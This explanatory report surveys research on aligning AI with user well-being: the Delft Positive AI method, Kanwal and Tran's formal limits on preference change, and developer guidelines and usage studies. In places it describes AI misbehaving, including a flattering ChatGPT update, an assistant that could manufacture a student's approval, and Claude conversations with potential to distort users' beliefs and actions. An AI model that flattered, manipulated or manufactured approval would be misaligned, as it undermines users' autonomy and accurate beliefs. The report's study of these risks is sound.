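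The students found the research on well-being overwhelming and didn't know when to stop reading. They also struggled to turn broad aims into measurements. "You don't really know when you are doing it right," one said. They became more confident as they tested their ideas against users' experiences, and were satisfied with their final designs.

Seventeen experts then judged the designs. All had expertise in design, ten also in AI, and seven also in well-being. For each product, they read an illustrated story of 700 to 900 words about a person using it. They then rated on a seven-point scale how believable the story was, how realistic the claimed benefits were, and how attractive and feasible a company would find the product to develop. The average ratings were moderately high.

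This is weak evidence that the designs would help anyone. Van der Maden and colleagues wrote the stories with the students, and in the MiHue story a lonely newcomer to Amsterdam soon finds a promising match. Two experts remarked that the stories were very positive. The researchers also note that they had no comparison group of students who were simply asked to design for well-being without the method, so the method may have added little to the students' own talent.

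The evaluation also left out the most important part of the method, which is measuring how a design affects users' lives and revising its goals in response. This wasn't possible because the designs were only concepts. The authors criticize value-sensitive design, an older approach to building ethical values into technology, for lacking ways to check whether a finished product realizes those values, but their own evaluation didn't check this either. The problem is common in the field. *Toward Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence for Users’ Digital Well-Being*, a systematic review of 240 papers, found that few turned human-centred values into structured, repeatable ways of designing and assessing systems.

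### IEEE 7010

IEEE 7010, published in 2020 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a standard for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human well-being. As van der Maden and colleagues describe it, developers use indicators from various areas of life, consult the people concerned, and repeat the assessment as the system develops. The standard therefore combines elements of a fixed objective and an adaptive process.

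The Positive AI method borrows parts of this standard, including its indicators and its consultation of stakeholders. The Positive AI paper argues that IEEE 7010 helps developers decide what well-being means, measure it and optimize for it, but doesn't tell designers how to use an assessment to improve a product. The method is meant to connect each measurement to a design decision. If viewers report losing sleep, for example, the team can use its earlier map of the service to identify autoplay as a possible cause.

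Set indicators have an advantage that the authors discuss less. They allow the comparisons between companies that Anderson and colleagues want, whereas a company that wrote its own questions could choose ones that made its product look good. But a set list could overlook something important, as standard questionnaires overlooked desks and Wi-Fi in 2020. The Positive AI method recommends using both general measures and local indicators, which costs more but makes both problems easier to notice.

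### Slow changes and fast software

Life satisfaction usually changes little from week to week, while a recommender can respond to every click. Van der Maden and colleagues regard this mismatch as a fundamental constraint. An algorithm that relies on quick feedback can learn that someone wants another episode, but not that they will be tired in a meeting the next morning. Similarly, a company that expects results every quarter may close a well-being team before its work can show any effect.

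The researchers propose intermediate measures that fall between clicks and life satisfaction. Netflix, for example, could ask viewers how their viewing affects their sleep, daily lives and long-term goals. These answers would arrive sooner than a change in life satisfaction and reveal more than clicks, but they would still be proxies that someone would have to validate.

The last two student rounds of the Delft surveys were about 150 days apart. A company that updated its recommender every day would have made about 150 changes in that time, and it could not tell from a rise in well-being which of them had helped. Introducing changes slowly, as the Positive AI method advises, would make it easier to tell, but the company might fall behind its competitors.

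A slow measure can still be useful if it doesn't have to guide each recommendation. The software could adjust its behaviour every day to meet a goal that people review every few months. They would use the slow measure to correct the goal, where speed matters less. The software could still do harm between reviews, so the company would also need faster warnings of serious problems.

### Who gets to take part

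People can take part in a design process without having much power over it. Van der Maden and colleagues repeat researcher Jonathan Stray's criticism that Facebook didn't involve the people affected when it introduced its MSI formula. Facebook had surveyed users while designing the formula, but it didn't ask them to help decide what the score was for. Students at Delft had more influence because they could criticize the questions and suggest what the university should do.

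Even so, only about 5% of Delft's 27,270 students completed the November 2021 survey. Those who did rated their lives 6.1 on average. If everyone else would have answered 5.0, the true average was just under 5.1. The survey could overstate the average if unhappy students were too exhausted to fill it in, or understate it if they were more likely to respond because they had the most reason to complain. Staff participation was higher, with about a third completing the June 2021 survey.

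The workshops were smaller still, and they included people who ran the university. Their presence made action more likely, because a dean who has read hundreds of students' answers may feel responsible for acting on them. It also gave those in charge a say in which requests counted as doable. One idea on the list was to make more counsellors and psychologists available, but van der Maden and colleagues don't report that the university did so.

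The researchers hope this kind of process could feel like a town hall meeting, where people work out together what they need. They address the problem of representation by consulting a varied group in depth, then surveying the wider population to see whether the group's views are typical. This corrects for an unusual group, but not for a low survey response rate. It also misses people who don't use the system but are affected by it, such as the woman whose partner wakes her when he comes to bed at 3 a.m. According to the 2024 article, the method doesn't yet fully support designing with users, and continuously involving varied communities takes a lot of resources.

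### What the loop keeps fixed

A critic could say that an adaptive process still has a fixed objective, because someone has to decide what to measure. In every round, the Delft researchers used life satisfaction, people's overall judgment of their own lives, as their "central measure" and checked how well other questions predicted it. By that test, a question about something valuable that doesn't make people more satisfied would look useless. A hedonist might have chosen mood as the central measure, and a list theorist might have counted belonging as a good in itself.

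Van der Maden and colleagues reply that nobody should reduce well-being to one metric, and that communities should regularly examine and update the measures. They admit that a questionnaire that keeps changing is hard to validate or compare over time. For example, students' ratings of where they studied rose from 5.4 in June 2021 to 6.6 in November 2021, but the June rating was for studying at home and the November rating was for studying on campus. The researchers leave open how to keep measures both up to date and stable.

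Some survey questions have to stay the same while others change, or nobody could tell whether life had improved or only the questions had changed. But the same questions don't have to stay forever. Delft could have kept its questions on belonging and loneliness for a year while students debated whether life satisfaction should remain central to the survey. This would have differed from a fixed objective only if the students' conclusion could change the survey. In a company, managers can prevent such a debate from starting. Van der Maden and colleagues note that companies may avoid research on well-being because bad results would damage their reputation.

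Revising the questions also doesn't show whether respondents have changed their standards. Students at Delft reported nearly as much life satisfaction in November 2021 as in June 2020, although far fewer felt that they belonged there. Belonging may matter less to a good student life than the researchers assumed. Students may instead have come to expect less from the university, and those who enrolled during the pandemic had never experienced it under normal conditions. Repeating the survey can't show which explanation is right, because students answer by whatever standards they have at the time.

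## A proposal to govern how AI changes preferences

An AI system may help form the standards by which its users judge their lives. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that developers track those standards and limit how far a system may shift them. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so developers should judge a system by how it changes people over time as well as by whether it satisfies their present wishes. They describe the proposal in the language of control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer changing systems such as aircraft. The proposal is only a sketch, and they report no experiments.

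### Three axioms about preferences

Kanwal and Tran's first axiom is that preferences are layered. On the same evening, a student may want to watch a video, pass chemistry, become a doctor and help other people. These wishes belong to four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. As evidence, Kanwal and Tran cite research on present bias, which shows that people give too much weight to immediate gratification even when it conflicts with their longer-term goals.

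The next axiom is that preferences change. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Later research found that this happens most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. People who ask an assistant for advice often have weak or uncertain preferences.

The last axiom is that people construct preferences through interaction, including when someone asks what they want. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the probabilities were identical. A developer who surveys users may therefore influence their answers.

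This evidence is strongest for the lower layers. Rewording a question can change a choice in an experiment, but that doesn't show that a chatbot can change someone's wish to be a doctor. Kanwal and Tran describe values as relatively persistent. They also cite an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users and shifted the emotions they expressed, but expressed emotions aren't preferences. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to supporting the axiom, since people given friendlier models became more inclined to seek AI companionship.

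### World, preferences and beliefs

Carroll and colleagues put a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single cognitive state. Kanwal and Tran build on that model but separate beliefs from preferences. At each step *t*, $x_t$ is the state of the world, $\theta_t$ the person's preferences in all their layers, and $b_t$ the person's beliefs about the world. The system takes an action $a_t$ within an interaction structure $m_t$, which covers how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. All of these affect what comes next:

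$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim \mathbb{P}(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Suppose a study assistant shows a student the full solution to a chemistry problem. Her homework is now finished, which is a change in the world. She may wrongly believe she understands the method, and she may be less willing to struggle with the next problem. The formula allows all three effects to occur at once and to influence one another.

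Keeping beliefs separate also lets a developer distinguish Bob, whose new preferences rest on false beliefs, from Diana, whose numbers were identical to his in the earlier model.

Kanwal and Tran separate the action from the interaction structure because the trained model determines the action, while designers and institutions decide the structure. If students who use the assistant lose interest in long texts, the model may have learned to recommend videos, or the designers may have put videos at the top of the page. The company would have to retrain the model in the first case and redesign the page in the second. It could identify the cause by showing randomly chosen students a different page with the same model behind it.

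The separation is harder to maintain in a chatbot, where the model's wording both gives the advice and frames it. Kanwal and Tran also expect future algorithms to plan actions and interaction structure together. That would give the model some of the choices that designers are now responsible for.

### Five constraints

A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions up to a final step *T*. The system tries to raise $R^\star(\tau)$, the person's true well-being over that trajectory. Nobody can observe $R^\star$, so the system works with an estimate. It may use only policies that satisfy five constraints, called "meta-preferences".

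Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's layers of preference. Kanwal and Tran's example is someone who works to support their family but works so much that the family suffers. The function $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how much the layers disagree about what to do in the current situation $s_t$, which consists of the world and the person's beliefs. The total over time must stay within a tolerance:

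$$J_{\text{coh}}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

The discount factor γ can reduce the weight given to distant conflict. If each layer assigns probabilities to possible actions, a developer can measure disagreement between layers by how much their probabilities differ.

Under reflective endorsement, the person must be reasonably satisfied with the trajectory when looking back from the end:

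$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

$D_{\text{refl}}$ is high if, by their final preferences $\theta_T$, they would rather have had some readily available alternative.

Bounded influence is the limit on manipulation. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, using some measure of distance *d*:

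$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t$$

*B* limits the total influence over the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ sets a limit at each step. The baseline might be minimal intervention, but Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it could be a human tutor.

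Epistemic integrity concerns the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. For each such belief $b^{(j)}$, the expected factual error $\mathcal{E}$ must not grow from one step to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_{t+1})\big] \le \mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_t)$$

In earlier research, Kanwal, Tran and others found that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting those beliefs changes the students' preferences. The constraint applies to factual errors, not moral disagreement. Read literally, it is too strict for teaching. For example, a chemistry teacher may give beginners a simplified picture of the atom, which could make one of their beliefs less accurate until the teacher corrects it a year later.

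The last constraint is empowerment under uncertainty, for which the paper gives no formula. When a system is unsure what someone wants, or their preferences are unstable, it should favour policies that keep their options open. Researchers often define empowerment as how strongly a person's actions influence which futures they can reach. A student who can reach four different careers by choosing different courses has more empowerment than one whose courses all lead to the same job. Kanwal and Tran add that the student's beliefs and preferences must also stay flexible, because an open career is of little use to her if she can no longer imagine wanting it.

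### Two study assistants

Suppose a number from 0 to 10 describes how much the chemistry student wants to solve problems by herself. One version of her assistant shows full solutions, and another gives hints. The table shows how the number would change over four weeks with each version, with only a textbook, and with a human tutor.

| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
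| Textbook only | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Human tutor | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Assistant that shows solutions | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Assistant that gives hints | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |

Let the distance be the ordinary difference, the budget *B* be 6 and the limit per step be 2. With the textbook as the baseline, each assistant uses 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 5 points of the budget and is never more than 2 points away. Both pass, even though one has made her more independent and the other less, because the distance doesn't measure the direction of a change. With the tutor as the baseline, the assistant that shows solutions uses 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points and fails, while the one that gives hints uses none. If the developer had chosen the textbook baseline and a budget of 4, the constraint would have ruled out both assistants, including the one that helped.

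The example also shows two problems that better formulas could fix. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so an assistant that took the student from 6 to 4 in one week would satisfy it as well as one that took four weeks. The sum counts a lasting change again at every step. If the hints left her permanently 2 points above the textbook baseline, that difference would keep using up the budget after the course ended, so over a long enough period the constraint would forbid any lasting influence.

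A more serious problem is that the formula compares averages. If an assistant were equally likely to raise her number by 2 or lower it by 2, her expected preference would match the baseline, and the measured influence would be zero. A developer could avoid this by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes.

To apply reflective endorsement, let $D_{\text{refl}}$ be the number of points by which the student, looking back, rates the best alternative she could easily have had above what she actually had, with a tolerance of 1. Suppose she spends the month with the assistant that shows solutions and then fails her exam. She now rates the month 4 and thinks a month of hints would have been a 7. The gap of 3 exceeds the tolerance, which rules this assistant out. But the day before the exam, she might have rated the month an 8 and wanted nothing different. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the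 result depends on when the evaluation takes place.

### An unknown goal and adjustable limits

The proposal still centres on a fixed objective, $R^\star$, which the system must estimate, and the constraints only restrict how the system pursues it. Kanwal and Tran define $R^\star$ as "true experienced well-being", covering both objective dimensions of flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. This definition combines elements of hedonism, objective list theory and desire theory without specifying how to weigh them. If chemistry makes the student accomplished and miserable, whether the student is better off depends on weights that someone still has to choose.

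A developer who knew $R^\star$ exactly might not need the constraints, because regret and lost independence would already lower the score to the extent that they were bad for the user. On this reading, the constraints protect against a wrong estimate, and a developer could relax them as estimates improved. Someone who thinks people should direct their own lives would keep the constraints even with a perfect estimate. The paper is compatible with both views, which would lead to quite different systems.

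If the constraints are meant to protect against errors in the estimate of well-being, the protection is incomplete. Suppose the estimate mistakenly rewards minutes spent studying. Among the policies that satisfy the constraints, the system will choose the one that yields the most minutes, and nothing in its objective discourages it from using the whole influence budget.

Whoever applies the proposal must also choose the four numerical limits, the baseline, the measure of distance, the division into layers and the way to estimate factual error. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open and say that they involve value judgments. Evidence can inform the choices but can't settle all of them. A researcher might discover how much an assistant changes students' wish to work independently, but that wouldn't determine how much change is acceptable. A company that profits from heavy use would have reason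 to choose loose limits, or to use a rival's equally absorbing app as the baseline.

Even an honest developer would find it difficult to choose the baseline. Suppose a girl's family and school have taught her that chemistry is for boys. She would avoid the subject without the assistant, so getting her interested in it would use up the assistant's budget. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. To pick a better one, the developer has to judge how the girl's life ought to have gone without the system.

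Influence is also hard to measure. A system can't observe preferences or beliefs directly, and by the third axiom, asking about them may alter them. Nobody can observe the same student both with and without the assistant, and randomized trials need many people to estimate even an average effect. Kanwal and Tran want the requirements to grow with a system's influence, so developers of a spelling checker, for example, would not have to make these measurements.

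The proposal improves on the strictest rule in Carroll and colleagues' model, under which any of a person's possible selves could veto a policy. A trainer could nudge Diana off her couch when she was tired, if the change stayed within bounds and she was glad of it later. But the formalism doesn't let Diana revise those bounds. A participatory process like the one at Delft could add that, and the bounds would then adapt as well as the estimates.

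### Approval that the system produced

The assistant that shows solutions failed the endorsement test because the student regretted her exam result. Suppose it had also spent the month reassuring her that exams measure very little and that there are better things in life than chemistry. She still fails the exam, but she cares less. She rates the month 7 and thinks a month of hints would have been a 6. Since she no longer prefers the alternative, $D_{\text{refl}}$ is zero, and the assistant passes the test because it influenced her more.

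Such reassurance manufactures endorsement, and a system optimized to satisfy the constraint could learn it without anyone intending it, much as a chatbot can learn flattery from ratings. The test of inner coherence has the same weakness. If the student's love of videos conflicts with her plan to become a doctor, the assistant can reduce the conflict by helping her study or by talking her out of medicine. Sen's overworked servant, who has stopped wanting what she can't expect to get, might score well on both endorsement and coherence.

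The other constraints offer some protection. If the assistant told her that medical schools ignore grades, it would violate epistemic integrity. Bounded influence would cap how far her standards could move. But an assistant can steer someone by choosing which true statements to mention, and a small push may be enough when a person is already wavering.

Kanwal and Tran say that other versions could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. This wouldn't help if the AI had already changed the person's preferences before the period began. Requiring endorsement at the start as well, similar to Pettigrew's rule for nudges, would rule out reassurance that teaches a student not to mind failing, because a student who wants to pass would reject it. It would also block some good changes, since a person who has never enjoyed a subject may see no reason to want to enjoy it.

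Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preference changes that come from learning, which leave people with better-informed preferences, from those that come from drift or a transformative new way of life. In the latter cases, the new preferences are no more rational than the old ones. People can also change their values deliberately, for instance by practising an art form to learn to appreciate it. If the student asks the assistant to help her enjoy chemistry, she approved of the influence before it began, so it can't have produced her approval.

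Another check is to tell her what the assistant did. In this report's terms, reflective endorsement requires informed reflection, but Kanwal and Tran's formula uses only her final preferences, whether or not she knows how they formed. If she withdraws her approval on learning that the assistant played down the exam because students complained less when it did, her earlier approval was weak evidence. If she still approves, that is stronger evidence, but not proof, because she judges the explanation by her changed standards.

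Developers could also randomly give some students solutions and others hints, then compare the groups' opinions. If each group approves of its own version and rejects the other, approval can't show which is better. If both groups prefer hints, that is much stronger evidence for hints, because the students who received solutions reached that view despite the influence on them. The developers would learn most by also testing whether students can solve a new problem unaided. That result doesn't depend on the students' opinions, but treating it as important means accepting an item from something like an objective list of what is good for people.

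### Who adapts to whom

Many researchers now describe influence between people and AI as mutual. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, object that current methods rely on static representations of preferences. Lupetti, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that the dominant approaches treat users as passive recipients of values specified in advance. They instead regard alignment as something people and systems build together as they interact.

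Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) give the most extensive version in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a review of 411 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024. Their framework has two directions. Aligning AI to humans means building people's values into a system, by training it or letting users customize it. Aligning humans to AI means helping people understand and criticize AI, work with it, and adjust to its effects. They prefer a plurality of human values to well-being as the target, partly because an act such as theft can be in a person's interest without being right.

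In the paper, "aligning humans to AI" includes AI literacy, auditing and knowing when to distrust a system, so it is less sinister than it sounds. The reason for studying people's side is sound. In one study the paper cites, explanations that AI developers considered effective did not help people find a system's errors. The 2025 conference version reports significant gaps in research on long-term interaction and mutual understanding.

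Adapting to AI can mean two different things. A student who learns to spot her assistant's mistakes depends on it less and has more control. If she learns to phrase her questions so that it stops misunderstanding her, she gains no control. She is making up for a fault in the product that the company may never find out about.

She also has very little power over the system. Suppose two million students use it and the company trains it on their average rating. If she changes her rating from 0 to 10, the average moves by 0.000005 points. The company can change the assistant for all two million overnight. OpenAI, for example, rolled out a more flattering ChatGPT in two days. The company also chooses what the system is trained to maximize, sees everyone's conversations and can run experiments on users without their knowledge.

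Each side therefore influences the other, but not as in a negotiation, where either side can refuse the other's terms. Students have more leverage together. A school that buys the assistant for 1,000 pupils can ask for changes or buy a different product, and a student union can publish complaints. Whether they can leave depends on what alternatives exist and whether students can take their work with them.

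Limits set for each individual also miss effects that appear at scale. If an assistant made each of two million students one percentage point less likely to study a foreign language, it would not influence any single student much, but there would be 20,000 fewer language learners. Kanwal and Tran recognize that preferences develop together across a population and leave this harder problem for later work. They cite a study in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work less diverse overall. A test of each person's satisfaction would detect the improvement but miss the loss of diversity.

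### Standards for an assistant's role

Under bounded influence, the verdicts on the study assistants depended on the baseline, and the most useful baseline was a human tutor. Choosing that baseline means deciding that the assistant should do what good tutors do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from such decisions. They want AI systems to meet standards suited to their social roles, with preferences treated as evidence of what people value rather than as the target. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that philosophers increasingly question whether preferences are concrete expressions of values.

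On this view, a fixed score is acceptable for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give help with maths homework as an example of where reward functions work, since it is usually clear how to weigh correctness against length. The same score is unlikely to be a good guide to the student's whole education, where she must weigh medicine against music and may find that neither is better.

For a general-purpose assistant, the proposal describes an ideal assistant that doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that what they want in one situation carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It respects the values behind a request, which may take priority over the request, and lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It also considers other people and might refuse to help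 its user harm them.

These standards can distinguish between influences that are equal when measured by distance. Both study assistants moved the student 2 points from the textbook baseline, but a tutor is supposed to make students more capable of working alone, and only the assistant that gives hints does that. Unlike a calculator, a tutor is also allowed to change students' preferences.

Role standards are less help with newer products. People have a fairly settled idea of a good tutor, but not of a good companion that is always available, remembers every conversation and costs a monthly fee. The standards for a friend don't obviously apply, because friends don't charge and have needs of their own. Standards can also conflict when one chatbot is tutor, editor and confidant in the same hour. They are also vague enough for a company to claim to meet them. A standard such as "don't manipulate"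 needs a test, and some of Kanwal and Tran's measures, applied over months, could provide one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone affected should decide through negotiation. They warn that a single system optimizing humanity's combined preferences would probably end in a "tyranny of creator values", because no developer able to build it would have an incentive to be impartial. They argue that negotiated norms require less of developers, who can gain from cooperation even if they are largely self-interested. This is more realistic than relying on benevolence, but companies have more money, information and lawyers than their users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that fair agreement may require a fair starting position, which technical work alone won't create. They want democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems, and wider participation in design.

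Where people can't agree on norms, the proposal is to use the ones they would hypothetically agree to. This avoids long negotiations, but someone has to work out what the people who weren't consulted would have accepted. If the AI company does this itself, its users are no better represented than before.

Negotiation is also vulnerable to manufactured endorsement. Students who spend ten years with assistants that hand them solutions may come to think that a good tutor does this, and they would bring that standard to the negotiations as adults. Teachers who remember other methods could object, though they may also be defending their own habits. If a society kept some schools without such assistants, the negotiations would at least include people who had formed their idea of a good tutor differently.

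## What developers' guidelines and laws say about user well-being

For now, the companies that sell AI assistants write most of the standards for how their products should treat people. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec. California and China have also adopted rules for chatbots that people treat as companions. All these texts fix some things in advance and leave others to the model, the user or later revision.

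### Two companies' guidelines

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as what they want now. Unlike apps built to hold people's attention, Claude is meant to be something people return to only for the reasons they would return to a friend who is good for them. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code usually doesn't want a programming lesson, so Claude can just write the code unless they have said they want to learn. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic says Claude should provide it and also encourage other sources of support.

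Anthropic tells Claude to draw on what people already know about being a good presence in someone's life, rather than reducing flourishing to a measure. Flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation count as harmful, moralizing and paternalism count as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth count as care. These resemble the role standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, except that Anthropic wrote its own. Anthropic also tells Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives, including risky ones.

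OpenAI organizes the Model Spec as a chain of command. Developers who build products on its models can change some rules, users can change others, and neither can change the rules at the "root" level. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section on users' ties to the real world. Under this section, the assistant can be friendly company but shouldn't encourage people to isolate themselves or depend on it emotionally. OpenAI also tells its models not to pursue revenue for the company as a goal.

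In an August 2025 product statement, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about how long people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they do what they came to do. It introduced break reminders for long sessions. It also wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't tell people whether to leave their partners, but should help them think it through. But in the same statement, OpenAI said it tracks whether people return each day, week or month, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

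### Ninety evenings of reassurance

Suppose a man with a new job pastes his manager's messages into an AI assistant every evening and asks it to tell him that he isn't about to be fired. After three months he is still doing this.

On the first evening, both companies' guidelines lead to much the same answer. The assistant should kindly tell him if the messages look routine, but it should not pretend they are if one of them criticizes his work.

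By the ninetieth evening, the guidelines differ more. Claude's response depends largely on whether he would endorse the habit on reflection. He might endorse it if a few minutes of reassurance help him sleep and he is doing well at work. Claude could then keep reassuring him, perhaps suggesting that he ask his manager for feedback. But if he has said that he wants to worry less, more reassurance works against that goal, and Claude should point this out. If he asks Claude to stop recommending a therapist, Anthropic allows Claude to comply as long as there are no signs of risk.

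OpenAI's model should also direct him towards his manager and friends. Because the rule on emotional reliance is at the root level, he can't remove it by saying he is happy with the arrangement. This protects him if the assistant has taught him to be happy with it, but it also overrides his judgment if he reached that view on his own.

In either case, the model needs access to the earlier evenings' conversations to detect the pattern. It also has to infer what he would endorse on reflection, and the previous 89 conversations may have influenced what he tells it. OpenAI has a further problem because his nightly visits improve one of the figures it tracks, while its guidelines discourage the dependence behind those visits.

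Both documents can change, and the companies decide how. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025 on how its models should behave and amended some passages of its document in response, but it chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

### Authorized guidance and imposed goals

Whether such a rule is paternalistic may depend on who chose it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them act in line with their deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. Seven of the 16 authors are from Google DeepMind, one is from OpenAI and one is from Anthropic, but the paper is a research agenda and doesn't bind their employers.

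The paper compares AI safety with twentieth-century psychology, in which psychologists learned a lot about mental illness before they studied what makes lives go well. Most safety training steers models away from bad behaviour, such as helping someone build a weapon. A model can avoid all prohibited behaviour and still flatter people or waste their time. The paper argues that developers should also aim at flourishing, and suggests that a model trained this way might avoid flattery without a separate rule against it. Its support for this hypothesis is an analogy with research in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms.

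The man with the new job illustrates their distinction. Suppose he tells the assistant in January that he wants to get through his evenings without checking, and asks it to remind him of this whenever he wants reassurance. When it does so in March, he has authorized the reminder. If the company instead decides that nightly reassurance is unhealthy and trains its model to limit it for all users, he may receive the same reminder word for word, but the company has imposed the goal. Laukkonen and colleagues think people should be able to choose either a system that simply follows instructions or one that supports their long-term development.

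By this test, OpenAI's root-level rule looks partly like an imposition, since no user can decline it. OpenAI could reply that the rule prevents harm. The authors want systems to remain safe, but they warn that calling something a safety measure can hide a value judgment. Their example is that few people object when a model refuses to help build a bomb, while a model may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently without anyone treating this as an ethical choice. Because the distinction between consent and imposition doesn't settle the question, someone still has to decide whether emotional reliance is more like a danger to prevent or a way of life some people prefer.

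If he withdraws his permission on a bad evening in March, his earlier consent also doesn't settle which of his wishes counts. The paper's definition favours his higher-order goal, but the paper also says he should keep control over what the system pursues.

The paper compares an assistant with a doctor or lawyer, whom people hire for their judgment while keeping the final say. The comparison supports giving unrequested advice, but it is weaker on accountability, because a doctor can lose their licence for serious misconduct and a patient can get a second opinion from someone who doesn't work for the same company.

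Laukkonen and colleagues combine hedonism, desire theory and objective lists with perfectionism, the view that people flourish by developing virtues and exercising their human capacities. They describe how these can reinforce one another. For example, someone who develops self-discipline may achieve more of their goals, and so become more satisfied and happier. Combining the theories works when they agree, but it gives an assistant little help with someone like Derek, whose greatest ambition would make him miserable.

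They also see a tension between the need for developers to keep updating a model's values as societies change and the need to keep those values stable enough to resist manipulation. They propose building general models that communities can adapt, with many separate bodies overseeing them. A religious school and a trade union could then give the same model different goals, though the company that trains the underlying model would still decide how much they could change.

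### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Guidelines describe what a company wants from its model. To find out what the model does in practice, Anthropic searched about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones in which Claude might undermine a person's own judgment (*Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, 2026).

The researchers, some of them from the University of Toronto, counted people as disempowered if talking to Claude made their beliefs less accurate, moved their value judgments away from their actual values, or led them to act against those values. A conversation alone rarely shows whether this happened, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have this effect. They filtered out purely technical conversations, had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the rest from "none" to "severe", and checked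 its ratings against human ratings.

| Type of potential | Example | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's self-diagnosis of a rare disease without caveats | About 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | Claude tells a user what to prioritize in a relationship | About 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes a complete message for a user to send to a partner | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,000 |

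About 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed disempowerment potential, compared with almost none about software. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* says that 1 in 1,300 conversations "led to" reality distortion, which is a stronger claim than the study makes. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that at the same rate, ChatGPT, which has more than 800 million weekly users, would have about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. That calculation assumes that ChatGPT and its users behave like Claude and its users, which nobody has shown.

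Anthropic also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. OpenAI ran into the same problem with its GPT-4o update.

Anthropic found that people rated conversations worse than usual when there were signs that they had acted on what Claude wrote and their value judgments or actions seemed to have been distorted. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote afterwards, "I regretted it instantly." But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

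These results support measuring outcomes later, as in the opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose, but also show where it fails. A later rating can reveal the harm of sending a cruel message, because the sender discovers the mistake when the reply arrives. But if a user has come to believe in a conspiracy, they may interpret every consequence as further proof, so someone has to check whether the belief is true.

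The comparison is limited because people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and because some of the signs that a person had acted were expressions of regret, which would naturally go with low ratings. The study also couldn't follow anyone after the conversation. Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic can't tell whether this was due to changes in Claude's behaviour, in its users or in how they give feedback.

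In most of these cases, users asked Claude "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and accepted the answer with little resistance, without Claude pressuring them. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy won't be enough. These cases also complicate the idea of authorized guidance, because the users asked for what they got. A man who asks Claude to write a message to his wife hasn't necessarily authorized it to decide what kind of husband he wants to be, but Claude may partly decide that by writing the whole message for him.

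### The survey of Claude users

For its report *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users about their lives in March 2026, and 624 of them answered again in September, according to Anews. The researchers measured life satisfaction and how people rated their capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships. They combined the answers with interviews that a version of Claude conducted and with records of how participants used Claude.

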